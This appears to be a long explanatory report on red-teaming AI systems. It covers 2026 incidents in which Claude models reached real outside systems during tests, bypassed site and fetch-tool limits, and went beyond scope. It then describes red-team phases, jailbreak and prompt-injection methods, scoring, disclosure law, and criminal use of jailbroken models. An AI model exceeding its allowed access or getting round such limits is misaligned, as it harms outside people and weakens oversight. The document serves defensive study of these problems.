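An agent that fails a test may email a real person or break into a real computer, while a chatbot that fails produces bad text, which the tester can delete. The fake mailbox in the example therefore needs a mail server that records outgoing messages without delivering them, and the contract should contain invented details.

Several incidents in 2026 showed how easily tests of models with tools can go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected. As is normal for such tests, the models were also running without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's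 released products.

The incidents were also difficult to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It had missed a set of tests that also had internet access, which included a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A team can find such incidents much more easily if it records which tests can reach the internet before running them.

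In another case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

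Tests unrelated to hacking can also cause trouble. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases, some involving US government websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

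Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. That is a good reason to block connections at the network level, where the agent can't change the rules, instead of relying on restrictions inside a tool.

A second layer can watch the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action early is useful because a judge that reads the transcript afterwards can't undo it, for example by recalling an email the agent has sent.

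Cutting off the internet makes tests less realistic, because testers must build copies of the websites and services the agent would normally use, and capable models often recognise these copies. But an agent that believes it is in a test can still harm people outside it if it has internet access. In the four security incidents, the models had been told that nothing around them was real.

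## How do red teams use the tools, from first scope to disclosure?

Before running an automated scan, a red team has to get permission, decide what an attacker might want, and connect the tools to the target. Afterwards, it has to check the results, get the faults fixed, and decide whom to tell.

In this invented example, an online furniture shop has a support chatbot that answers questions, looks up orders and gives refunds of up to £50. It runs on a commercial model accessed through an API. The shop hires an outside team to attack the chatbot before launch.

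OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides a red-teaming job into eight phases. It builds on a shorter guide that OWASP (2025) announced the year before. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when a draft was open for comment. The table applies the phases to the shop's chatbot.

| Phase | What the tools do | What people decide |
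| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning and scoping | Very little | What the team may attack and which harms matter |
| Reconnaissance | Send questions that help identify the model and its filters | Which of the resulting guesses to trust |
| Surface mapping | List the inputs they can reach | Where an outsider could insert text, such as a product review |
| Exploitation | Send attacks, adapt them and score the replies | Which weak spots to pursue |
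| Persistence and escalation | Repeat an attack in new sessions | Whether the chatbot's memory or permissions make a flaw worse |
| Impact assessment | Record the data and actions each attack reached | How much harm would follow in real use |
| Reporting | Calculate success rates | Which verdicts are right and how serious each finding is |
| Remediation | Rerun the attacks that worked | Which repair to make and whether to launch |

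Ordinary scans are weakest at detecting attacks that persist across conversations. If every attack starts in a fresh conversation, the scan can't show whether a false note planted in the chatbot's memory today will change a refund next week.

### Permission and the threat model

The shop can let the team attack its chatbot, but another company owns the model, so the team must also read that company's terms. For example, OpenAI's *Red teaming* tells users of the company's managed testing service to submit only assets they own or have express authorisation to test.

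The written scope should name the systems the team may touch, the systems that are off limits, the accounts the team will use, a spending limit, and a person who can stop the test at any hour. The refund tool connects to a payment company that hasn't agreed to the test, so the team works on a copy of the chatbot with made-up customers and a fake payment service.

Much larger companies have got this wrong. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, blame the recent breaches of outside websites during AI tests on developers who skipped basic precautions. Liability for such breaches is unsettled. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports a US debate over whether to use the existing computer-crime law, consumer-protection rules or new legislation.

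In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues on Microsoft's AI red team advise starting a threat model with the possible harm and working backwards to the ways somebody could cause it. The shop's worst outcomes might be giving a customer's address to a violent former partner and paying refunds to people who never bought anything. The former partner probably has one ordinary account and plenty of patience, while a refund thief might open hundreds of accounts. The team should test for both kinds of attacker.

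A model can cause harm without an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a model gives it to an ordinary user by accident than when someone deliberately elicits it. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot how to mend a broken cot and get dangerous advice.

The plan also depends on what the model can do. Many small models can't read base64, a common way of encoding text, so testing them with base64-encoded attacks would waste time.

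### How instructions shape the findings

Next, the team writes instructions for the people or models that will do the testing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from one sentence to more than 500 words.

To test how much this matters, they then took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers and had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For example, the vaguest version might name only physical harm, and the most detailed a particular poison. An attacker model followed each of the 45 versions, using PAIR to refine 100 attacks against each of five open models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results, and the rates below are shares of those.

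| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Harm named vaguely, in some detail, precisely | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Some of the differences were much larger on individual models. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3% when they named a specific physical harm. But a general instruction lets the attacker choose a milder harm, and mild and severe harms count equally toward the success rate. The higher rate may therefore reflect easier attacks rather than better ones.

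The results for examples and definitions are weaker evidence because these features came with the five original sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways. All the testers were models, so people might respond differently. In the study's statistical model, the four features in the table account for only about 6% of the variation in results.

Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions along with the success rate, which is sensible even if the effects turn out to be smaller. A team whose instructions mention only refunds will probably find problems with refunds, so nobody should take its report as reassurance about addresses.

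OpenAI often gives outside experts open-ended instructions when it is looking for new risks, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). More structured tests may come with a set threat model and a fixed format for results. The shop's team could explore freely for a day before writing detailed goals.

### Connecting to a real application

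Connecting the tools to the target is laborious, although none of OWASP's eight phases is named after it. Walton (2026), in *LLMHaxor Update*, describes the difficulties from the point of view of a tester at the security consultancy TrustedSec. A year earlier, testers had to write adapters before they could use PyRIT or a similar framework on a client's application. garak and Augustus have made this simpler, and testers now often only have to adjust a message template.

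The tester still has to stay logged in, obtain access tokens (temporary passes that the application issues), and notice when they expire. Suppose the shop's tokens last 30 minutes and the scan takes two hours. For the last hour and a half, the application answers every attack with an error message. A detector that looks for leaked addresses finds none, so three-quarters of the scan looks safe. The team should therefore keep sending ordinary questions throughout the scan to check that the application still answers them normally.

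Chat windows increasingly use WebSockets instead of ordinary web requests. Walton's tool, LLMHaxor, relies on a commercial testing program that couldn't carry out its attacks over WebSockets, so Walton wrote a component that translates between them and ordinary web requests.

Some clients also require testers to use a machine the client provides, which may have no internet access and no way to install the packages a tool needs. LLMHaxor runs from the user's own folder with a small local model. Walton is promoting the tool, but anyone who tests other companies' systems can face this problem. The team has to decide whether a small attacker model is good enough or whether to press the client for a better set-up.

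### The broad scan and the focused tests

A broad scan shows the team where to look more closely. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents a first scan as something developers can run on hardware they already own. In this example, garak sends the shop's chatbot 1,200 prompts five times each and collects 6,000 replies. The software automates nearly all of this stage, but the team has to choose the probes. Probes for prompt injection and leaked personal data matter more here than probes for malware.

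Suppose the chatbot refuses direct requests for another customer's address but sometimes gives it to people who say they are arranging a gift. The team can then give PyRIT the goal of obtaining an address and have an attacker model pursue it over several messages.

It is also worth attacking the chatbot by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and the most effective attacks tend to combine weaknesses in different parts of a system. In one operation, the testers prompted an application in a less widely used language to discover its internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data.

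In another operation, the flaw was in a video application rather than the model. The application used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program, which let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. A scanner that only sends text to a model would miss this flaw.

### Checking 6,000 replies

garak's detectors flag 300 of the 6,000 replies, a raw failure rate of 5%. The team reads all 300 and confirms 120 as real failures. The other 180 are false alarms, such as replies that repeat an address the customer has just typed.

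The detectors may also have missed failures among the 5,700 replies they didn't flag. The team reads a random 200 of these and finds two failures, or 1%. If the same rate holds for all 5,700, then

missed failures ≈ 2 ÷ 200 × 5,700 = 57

all failures ≈ 120 + 57 = 177

failure rate ≈ 177 ÷ 6,000 = 2.95%.

By this estimate, the detectors missed about a third of the failures, but they raised so many false alarms that the raw failure rate is still higher than the true rate.

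The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two failures. If the team had found one failure in the sample, it would have estimated 29 missed failures, and if it had found three, it would have estimated 86. The table shows how the uncertainty depends on the sample.

| Unflagged replies read | Failures found | Estimated missed failures | Overall failure rate (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
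| 200 | 2 | 57 | 2.1% to 5.4% |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% to 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 57 | 2.5% to 3.7% |

The interval from the team's actual sample includes the raw 5%, so the team can't even be confident that the true rate is lower. Reading 1,000 replies would settle that but take five times the effort. If that is too much work, the team could read more of the replies to probes about addresses, where a missed failure would be most serious, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

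The estimate covers only these 6,000 replies. It doesn't show how often customers will run into a failure, because most customers won't send attacks.

A person should check each apparent leak against the facts. Microsoft tested PyRIT on Gandalf, a public game in which a chatbot guards a password. In one published conversation, the chatbot gives the password as "COLOLOCO" and the scorer records a success, but the correct password was "COCOLOCO". The scorer checked only whether the reply contained a password. The shop's chatbot could likewise invent an address, so the team has to check any address it gives against the test database.

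Some replies need an expert to judge them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that model judges work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. They also recommend mental health support for testers, who can have to read a lot of disturbing text.

### PyRIT in Microsoft's own operations

Microsoft reported in 2024 that its red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. Bullwinkel and colleagues count over 80 operations covering more than 100 products by October of that year, so Microsoft's figure may be a count of products.

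The best-documented case is Phi-3, a series of small models whose weights Microsoft published in 2024. The red team spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing versions of the models for 15 kinds of harm. It imitated a less skilled attacker, who simply asked for harmful content in English, and a more skilled one, who used encodings, translations and well-known jailbreaks.

In Microsoft's showcase for PyRIT, the tool rewrote the prompts, sent them in bulk and scored the replies, with separate scoring instructions for each kind of harm. It also ran conversations of five or eight turns in which an attacker model kept prompting for harmful content. But people carried out the more sophisticated, Crescendo-like conversations by hand.

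The developers then trained the models further, and the red team attacked them again. Microsoft calls this a break-fix cycle. After several rounds, harmful replies had fallen significantly in every category. This is good evidence that the training fixed many of the problems the team had found, but weaker evidence that the models would resist unfamiliar attacks, because the same team's findings had guided the training.

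### From report to repair

The shop's 120 confirmed failures might come from six faults. Suppose one fault made the chatbot rude in 70 replies and another exposed an address in three. The report should list the address leak first, because it could get someone hurt.

For each finding, OpenAI usually asks its outside testers to record the prompts and replies, the type of problem, how serious it is, and how they judged that. The company then has to decide whether the behaviour breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as a key challenge. The shop might face the same decision if the chatbot offered an unhappy customer a free cushion.

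The shop could then fix a fault in several ways. Further training can make a model refuse more reliably, but in this example only the provider can train the model. A filter that blocks outgoing addresses is quick to add, but an attacker might get around it by asking the chatbot to spell the address backwards. The shop could also redesign the order search so that it takes the customer's identity from the login and ignores any name the model supplies. The model would then never receive another customer's address, so no prompt could make it reveal one.

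Redesign is the best repair here. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that if a model receives both private information and untrusted text, its operator has to assume that the private information can leak. Redesigning the order search won't make the chatbot more polite, though, so the shop would have to rely on training, a better system prompt or a filter to do that.

After the repair, the team reruns the attacks that worked and tries new ones against the same weakness. It also checks that customers can still see their own orders. According to NeuralTrust, the draft manual recommended turning successful attacks into regression tests and adding a way to detect each confirmed attack in live use.

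To test the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts modeled on its testers' prompts, then used a classifier to check how the system handled them. This gives a company a larger test that it can repeat cheaply, though the new prompts will probably resemble the testers'.

The shop should repeat its tests with every release and whenever the provider changes the model. The guide from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) covers red teaming both before and after release.

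### Telling the developer and the public

If the gift story also works on other companies' chatbots, the weakness may be in the model, and fixing the shop's order search won't protect those companies. Microsoft asks PyRIT users to report such flaws to the model's developer or the platform that hosts it.

Security researchers normally use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak technique can also speed up misuse. It is harder to say when publishing a jailbreak becomes safe, though, because a company can patch faulty code but may never fully remove a model's vulnerability to a certain kind of story.

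Some flaws get a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public list of flaws in particular products. Microsoft 365 Copilot got one in 2025 for EchoLeak, an indirect prompt injection that could leak a company's data without any user clicking on anything. A model's general weakness to role-play attacks doesn't fit the list well, because there is often no fixed version to install.

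The AI vulnerability database AVID is a better place to report such behaviour. garak can convert a scan report into AVID's format. The team should still check the findings first, or it will add false alarms to the database.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. A flaw that only a red team has used doesn't trigger this duty. In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent*, Constantin (2026) contrasts the new deadline with OWASP's latest list of risks for language-model applications. The list ranks excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its job requires, third, up from sixth, but the reporting rule is aimed at other problems.

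Companies also pay outsiders to find flaws, through bounties for individual reports or through contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes an indirect prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Participants attacked agents in simulated environments that Gray Swan had tested for escape routes. A person had to direct each agent, and anyone who ignored an agent's misbehaviour couldn't enter again.

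Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. In response, the company has added beginners' challenges and certificates. Contests are a good way to collect many different attacks. People still matter, even though GPT-Red beat typical human attacks in OpenAI's comparison. But participants work on scenarios set by the organisers, so a contest is a poor way to discover a harm that nobody has considered.

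### The legal position of outside researchers

A researcher who tests the shop's chatbot uninvited has much less protection than the shop's team, which has a contract. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute security research done in good faith, but a company can still sue the researcher or close their account.

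The policy also may not cover all AI research, Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty company HackerOne told Johnson (2026) in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a researcher who shows that a chatbot gives worse advice to some ethnic groups may not have found a security flaw in the usual sense.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish researchers who follow certain rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two such promises, one not to sue researchers and one not to suspend their accounts. HackerOne launched its own version in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support the researcher if somebody else does. Adoption is voluntary, so research on the systems of companies that haven't adopted it isn't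 covered.

The large developers have kept more control. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and commissions their work. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers to do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists, and to avoid taking or deleting data. Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing.

These restrictions affect what the public learns. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply, and left those models out. They had authorisation to test one closed model, and the other models they used had licences that allow adversarial testing. Researchers who follow the rules will tend to learn most about open models, even though far more people may use the closed ones.

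Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, reviewed ten US state bills, four of which have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills place duties on large developers and create no new offences for researchers, but none has a safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model. Disclose.io infers that a developer that must plan for cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, so a red team that uses a commercial model to write its attacks may get more refusals. No bill requires such refusals. Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation and so excludes a test that the owner has approved.

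Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial tests. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The duty falls on the model's provider, so it doesn't apply to the furniture shop.

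Article 55 gives outsiders no right to run the tests. But signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against the evaluators for testing or publishing if the evaluators follow certain rules. A signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

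## Do open tools help defenders more than attackers?

A thief could have downloaded the same tools that the furniture shop's red team used under contract. Promptfoo's scanner runs on the user's computer and can attack any application the computer can reach, but it can't check whether the application's owner has agreed to the test.

Both attackers and defenders can use these tools, so the answer depends on how much each side would lose without them. Attackers would still have published papers, criminal forums, and general-purpose models that can write a script on request. Defenders would have the same papers and models, but fewer of them would test their systems.

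Suppose 1,000 companies run chatbots with the same flaw, and attackers succeed against 5% of those that haven't fixed it. Without an open tool, 100 companies find and fix the flaw. With one, 400 do, but attackers also get better at exploiting it. The table shows how high the attackers' success rate could go before the tool did more harm than good. All the numbers are invented.

| Share of repairs that work | Companies still exposed without the tool | Companies still exposed with it | Break-even success rate for attackers |
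| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 900 | 600 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 950 | 800 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 990 | 960 | 5.2% |

In the first row, attackers succeed against 900 × 5% = 45 companies without the tool, and 45 ÷ 600 is 7.5%. The tool could therefore raise attackers' success rate from 5% to 7.5% without doing net harm. A tool mostly helps attackers if nobody can fix the flaws it finds. If only one repair in ten works, a relative increase of about 3% in attackers' success rate would cancel out the benefit.

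The example is simpler than real life, where attackers look for companies that haven't tested and some flaws do far more damage than others. But it shows why debates about publishing attacks soon turn to repairs.

### What defenders would lose

Derczynski and colleagues concede that garak may at first help malicious users attack live models, but they expect it to make language models safer overall, as long as people report the weaknesses they find. They reason from conventional computer security, where published exploits have pushed researchers to develop defences. The work they cite covers how people report and handle software flaws, so their 2024 claim about language models was a forecast.

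The case that open tools favor defenders is stronger on skill, because many security teams have never built or tested an AI system and people who have are scarce. A ready-made collection of attacks also saves a defender much more work than it saves a criminal, since the defender has to try many attacks and repeat them after every change. A criminal needs only one attack that works on one target, and can spend weeks on it.

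General-purpose models have weakened this argument somewhat, because a coding model can write a simple attack loop in minutes for a bank's security team or a thief. But unlike a thief, a bank that wants to compare this month's chatbot with last month's needs the same tests, judges and report format each time, and someone has to maintain them.

Published attacks also make a flaw harder to ignore. A tester with one of these tools might need only an afternoon to produce a transcript in which the company's own chatbot reveals a customer's address. A manager would find it much harder to put off dealing with that transcript than with a general warning that chatbots leak data.

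### What attackers would lose

A user can start a garak scan with one command and without understanding any of the attacks, which is the usual worry about packaging them. But the scan produces a list of prompts that worked, and someone who wants to steal from a bank's customers still has to work out how to use one of them to do it. The scan also sends the target thousands of strange messages, which the bank may notice. PyRIT and promptfoo are more useful to a thief because they can pursue a chosen goal over a whole conversation.

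Attackers can get much of this help elsewhere, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals who ran campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, a suspected Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware, rewrite anything they caught, and repeat until they found nothing. Adaptive red-teaming tools use the same loop of testing and revising, which the group built for itself.

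Attackers also benefit from reuse. Once someone finds a jailbreak for a popular model, others can copy it, while each company that uses the model has to protect its own application. But OpenRT concludes that static attacks are increasingly brittle. Publishing an adaptive attack program therefore probably helps attackers more than publishing another list of prompts.

Open tools help attackers more with prompt injection than with jailbreaks. An attacker who wants a model to write malware doesn't have to jailbreak a particular one, because they can look for another that will do it. But stealing from a particular bank's customers through prompt injection requires attacking that bank's chatbot. The bank can do more about this kind of attack, though, by restricting which records and actions the chatbot can reach.

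### How readily models help with hacking

In September 2026, the data and testing company Scale AI measured how easy it is to shop around for a model that will help with cyber misuse. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the company sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, and each test was a single message. A language model judged the replies and counted a violation if a reply was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

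The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1% (at most 18 prompts).

Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, companies and governments, so it gains if readers think the problem is serious. The model that judged the responses may also have made mistakes. An error rate of a few percentage points could account for most of the violations by the two best models, but not for a gap between 44% and 16%. Because each test was a single message, the results show little about what an attacker could get from the closed models over a conversation.

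Oathout and colleagues use the result to argue against refusing too many requests. They believe most people who ask a model for security help are developers, students and defenders. If a closed model won't explain how a port scanner works, a developer loses the help, while an attacker goes to a model that will answer. The same reasoning supports publishing red-teaming tools, since withholding a tool does little good if attackers have an easy substitute.

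The argument's weak point is that a permissive model may be a poor substitute for a closed one. The test measured whether a reply was specific enough to act on, not whether an attack based on it would succeed. If closed models are much better at hacking, a criminal still has a reason to jailbreak them and would benefit from a tool that helps.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also remove much of the model's safety training, so they gain almost nothing from a published jailbreak. The jailbreak puts businesses at risk if they built a chatbot on an old copy and never replaced it.

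### How far the Metasploit comparison holds

An exploit in Metasploit normally works on particular versions of a program. Once the program's maker writes a patch, machines that install it are safe from that exploit. Publishing the exploit pressures the maker to fix the flaw and lets machine owners test the patch. Derczynski and colleagues compare garak to Metasploit but don't measure whether Metasploit prevented more break-ins than it caused, so the belief that it helped defenders more than attackers is partly an assumption.

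The comparison works well for faults in the software around a model. For example, tying the furniture shop's order search to the customer's login is an ordinary software patch.

Training may reduce a weakness in the model itself without removing it. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's imitations of a model's private reasoning worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and, after repeated rounds of training, less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but a 10% failure rate would be poor for a software patch. If an attack works on 10% of tries and the tries are independent, an attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The true chance may be much lower, because 10% is an upper limit and tries against the same target often fail for the same reason.

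Some weaknesses last for years. The programmer Simon Willison has wondered whether Anthropic ever dealt with the gradient-based suffix attacks that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Anthropic has since put much of its effort into classifiers, which are separate filters that look for jailbreaks and can block an attack even if the model is still vulnerable.

Hosted models do have an advantage over ordinary software, because the provider can update a model for every customer at once. A patch for a web server protects nobody until the server's owner installs it, and Anthropic found criminals racing to exploit flaws before that happens. The provider of a hosted model can also see attacks arriving, which the maker of a web server usually can't. After researchers reported that somebody had used Claude against Mexican government networks, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, according to a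 news report reproduced in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* (Schneier, 2026). The company also told reporters that it feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude. Banning an account makes the next attempt harder, though it doesn't repair the model.

The precedent supports publishing tests for application faults, such as missing permission checks. It gives much less support for publishing new jailbreaks, especially ones that work on models people can download.

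### What criminals have used

In one recent case, a Russian-speaking criminal who goes by Trim posted a guide on a Russian cybercrime forum to six ways of getting Claude Opus to write malware (Maor, 2026). Maor's *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* dates the post to 13 March, while *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 31 March, although both draw on the same research by the security company Cato Networks.

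On 21 June, Trim returned with an automated scanner that looks for flaws in websites and ways to exploit them. The scanner used Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue the most serious flaws and GLM-5, an open-weight model, to write reports. Trim advertised full website scans in under ten minutes and offered free access to the first 50 testers.

Maor describes no open red-teaming tool for language models. The guide describes ways to prompt a model by hand, and another forum member confirmed that they worked. Trim also recommended buying access to Claude from a black-market reseller for $4, and built the product's main instructions from what Trim said was a leaked system prompt for Anthropic's Fable 5. Maor thinks the leak is enormously important because the prompt reveals the model's rules. This seems exaggerated, since Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps and a model's refusals come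 largely from its training.

Trim's product did rely on open tools of another kind. It included 14 scanning programs, and the five that Maor names (Nuclei, ffuf, katana, subfinder and gitleaks) are security tools that defenders use every day. They test websites and look for leaked passwords, and none attacks language models. Trim might have used garak or PyRIT while developing the jailbreaks without mentioning it, but nothing in the account suggests this, and the methods it describes didn't require either tool.

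Trim treated open-weight models as a fallback for when Claude refused, and still built the finished product around Claude. At least one criminal evidently thought the closed model was worth the extra trouble, which suggests that permissive models are not a complete substitute.

Anthropic's cases follow the same pattern of attackers using conventional tools. A French-speaking criminal with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys with TruffleHog, an open program that companies use to find their own leaks. Anthropic also warns about PentAGI, a free framework whose AI agents carry out the steps of a cyberattack, because it gives anyone who downloads it much of the structure that a suspected state-backed group used in 2025. PentAGI and garak are both open tools that involve language models, but evidence about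 one shouldn't count against the other, because PentAGI uses models to attack computers, while garak attacks the models themselves.

Criminals can also get jailbreaks without any of these tools. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes offers of jailbreaks for Claude models on the messaging service Telegram. One forum member claimed to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt a day after the model's release. A year earlier, Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025) reported on a criminal version of Grok that was the ordinary model with specially written instructions. These sellers may exaggerate, because their income depends on looking skilful, but jailbreaks are plainly available.

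This evidence doesn't rule out attackers using garak, PyRIT or promptfoo. Criminals rarely list their software, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so the cases may not be typical. Model providers could produce better evidence. Many of garak's prompts are fixed and public, so a provider could search its records for them and count how many came from accounts it later banned. A single match might come from somebody who copied a prompt from a paper, but hundreds in a row from one account would almost certainly come from a scan.

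The record so far suggests that open tools for red-teaming and reverse-engineering language models have added little to serious crime, while ordinary security tools and the models themselves have added a lot. Attacks on agents could change this, because a criminal who wants to hijack a company's agent could use a program that tries out prompt injections. Anthropic already lists prompt injection of poorly protected AI deployments among the methods of opportunistic hackers.

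### Ways of limiting the harm

A developer worried about misuse has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table compares five ways to limit the harm.

| Option | Whom it can stop | Main cost to defenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the affected companies first | Attackers who would have learnt the method from its publication, but only until it comes out | A delay before others can test for it |
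| Publishing the code but not the attack prompts | People who copy ready-made prompts | Outsiders can't check or repeat the tests |
| Restrictive licence terms | People who obey licences | Legal uncertainty for honest testers |
| A hosted service that requires authorisation | People who can't pass the checks or get hold of an account | The price, and sharing details of flaws with the supplier |
| Withholding the tool | Nearly everybody outside the developer | Nobody else can test with it |

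Telling the vendor about an attack before releasing it suits a new attack on a particular product. It is less useful for a tool like garak, whose maintainers normally want a published paper or other evidence behind each new probe. The attack is often public before a contributor adds it, so any delay has to come earlier, when the researchers decide whether to publish.

Restricting the prompts is fairly easy because the tools already keep them separate from the code that sends them. A private collection also stays out of models' training data, so it remains a fair test for longer. However, the restriction does little against an attacker model, since anyone who has the program can use it to write new prompts. It also mainly hurts small companies, which are the least likely to get access to a private collection.

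**Licence terms** are the weakest option. Garak's Apache licence and the MIT licence of PyRIT and promptfoo let anyone use the tools for any purpose. Derczynski and colleagues advise users to get proper authorisation before a test, but don't require it. Making this a licence condition would do little to deter somebody like Trim, who was already using a black-market key, but it might well deter a cautious company, whose lawyers would want to know exactly what counted as authorisation.

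The operator of a hosted service can control its use by checking customers, keeping records and closing accounts. OpenAI's managed red-teaming product works this way. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI also opened two levels of access to its security models, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August for approved defenders doing explicitly authorised work.

The checks are only as reliable as the evidence they use. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. Those payments would make that person look like a respectable security researcher. Attackers can also use someone else's account. In another of the cases, criminals spent about three weeks using an AI key stolen from a victim.

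A developer can also give access to a few chosen testers. In May 2025, OpenAI arranged for the UK AI Security Institute to begin attacking its safeguards against biological misuse, as an ongoing collaboration rather than a check before a single launch. This keeps dangerous findings among a few people, but it excludes ordinary businesses that want to test a support chatbot.

OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-Red. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company considers it too dangerous for anyone else to use. OpenAI's own explanation is more restrained. The company says that holding GPT-Red apart from the released models keeps its malicious skills away from attackers, while the released models still benefit from its attacks.

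That decision is consistent with supporting open tools, because GPT-Red would give attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. Garak mostly collects attacks that are already public, while GPT-Red generates new ones. By the end of its training, it could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI could train its own next model against those attacks, but it couldn't fix other companies' models or the many applications that still used older models.

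OpenAI published a description of how it trained GPT-Red. This probably helps defenders more than criminals, because repeating the work takes computing power that a rival AI developer could afford but a gang couldn't.

Withholding GPT-Red still has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claims about it, and a hospital that builds an agent on another company's model can't test it against the strongest known attacker. OpenAI also gets a commercial advantage, because only its models train against GPT-Red. OpenAI could reduce these drawbacks without releasing GPT-Red, for example by using it to attack other developers' models at their request and giving them the results privately.

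### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

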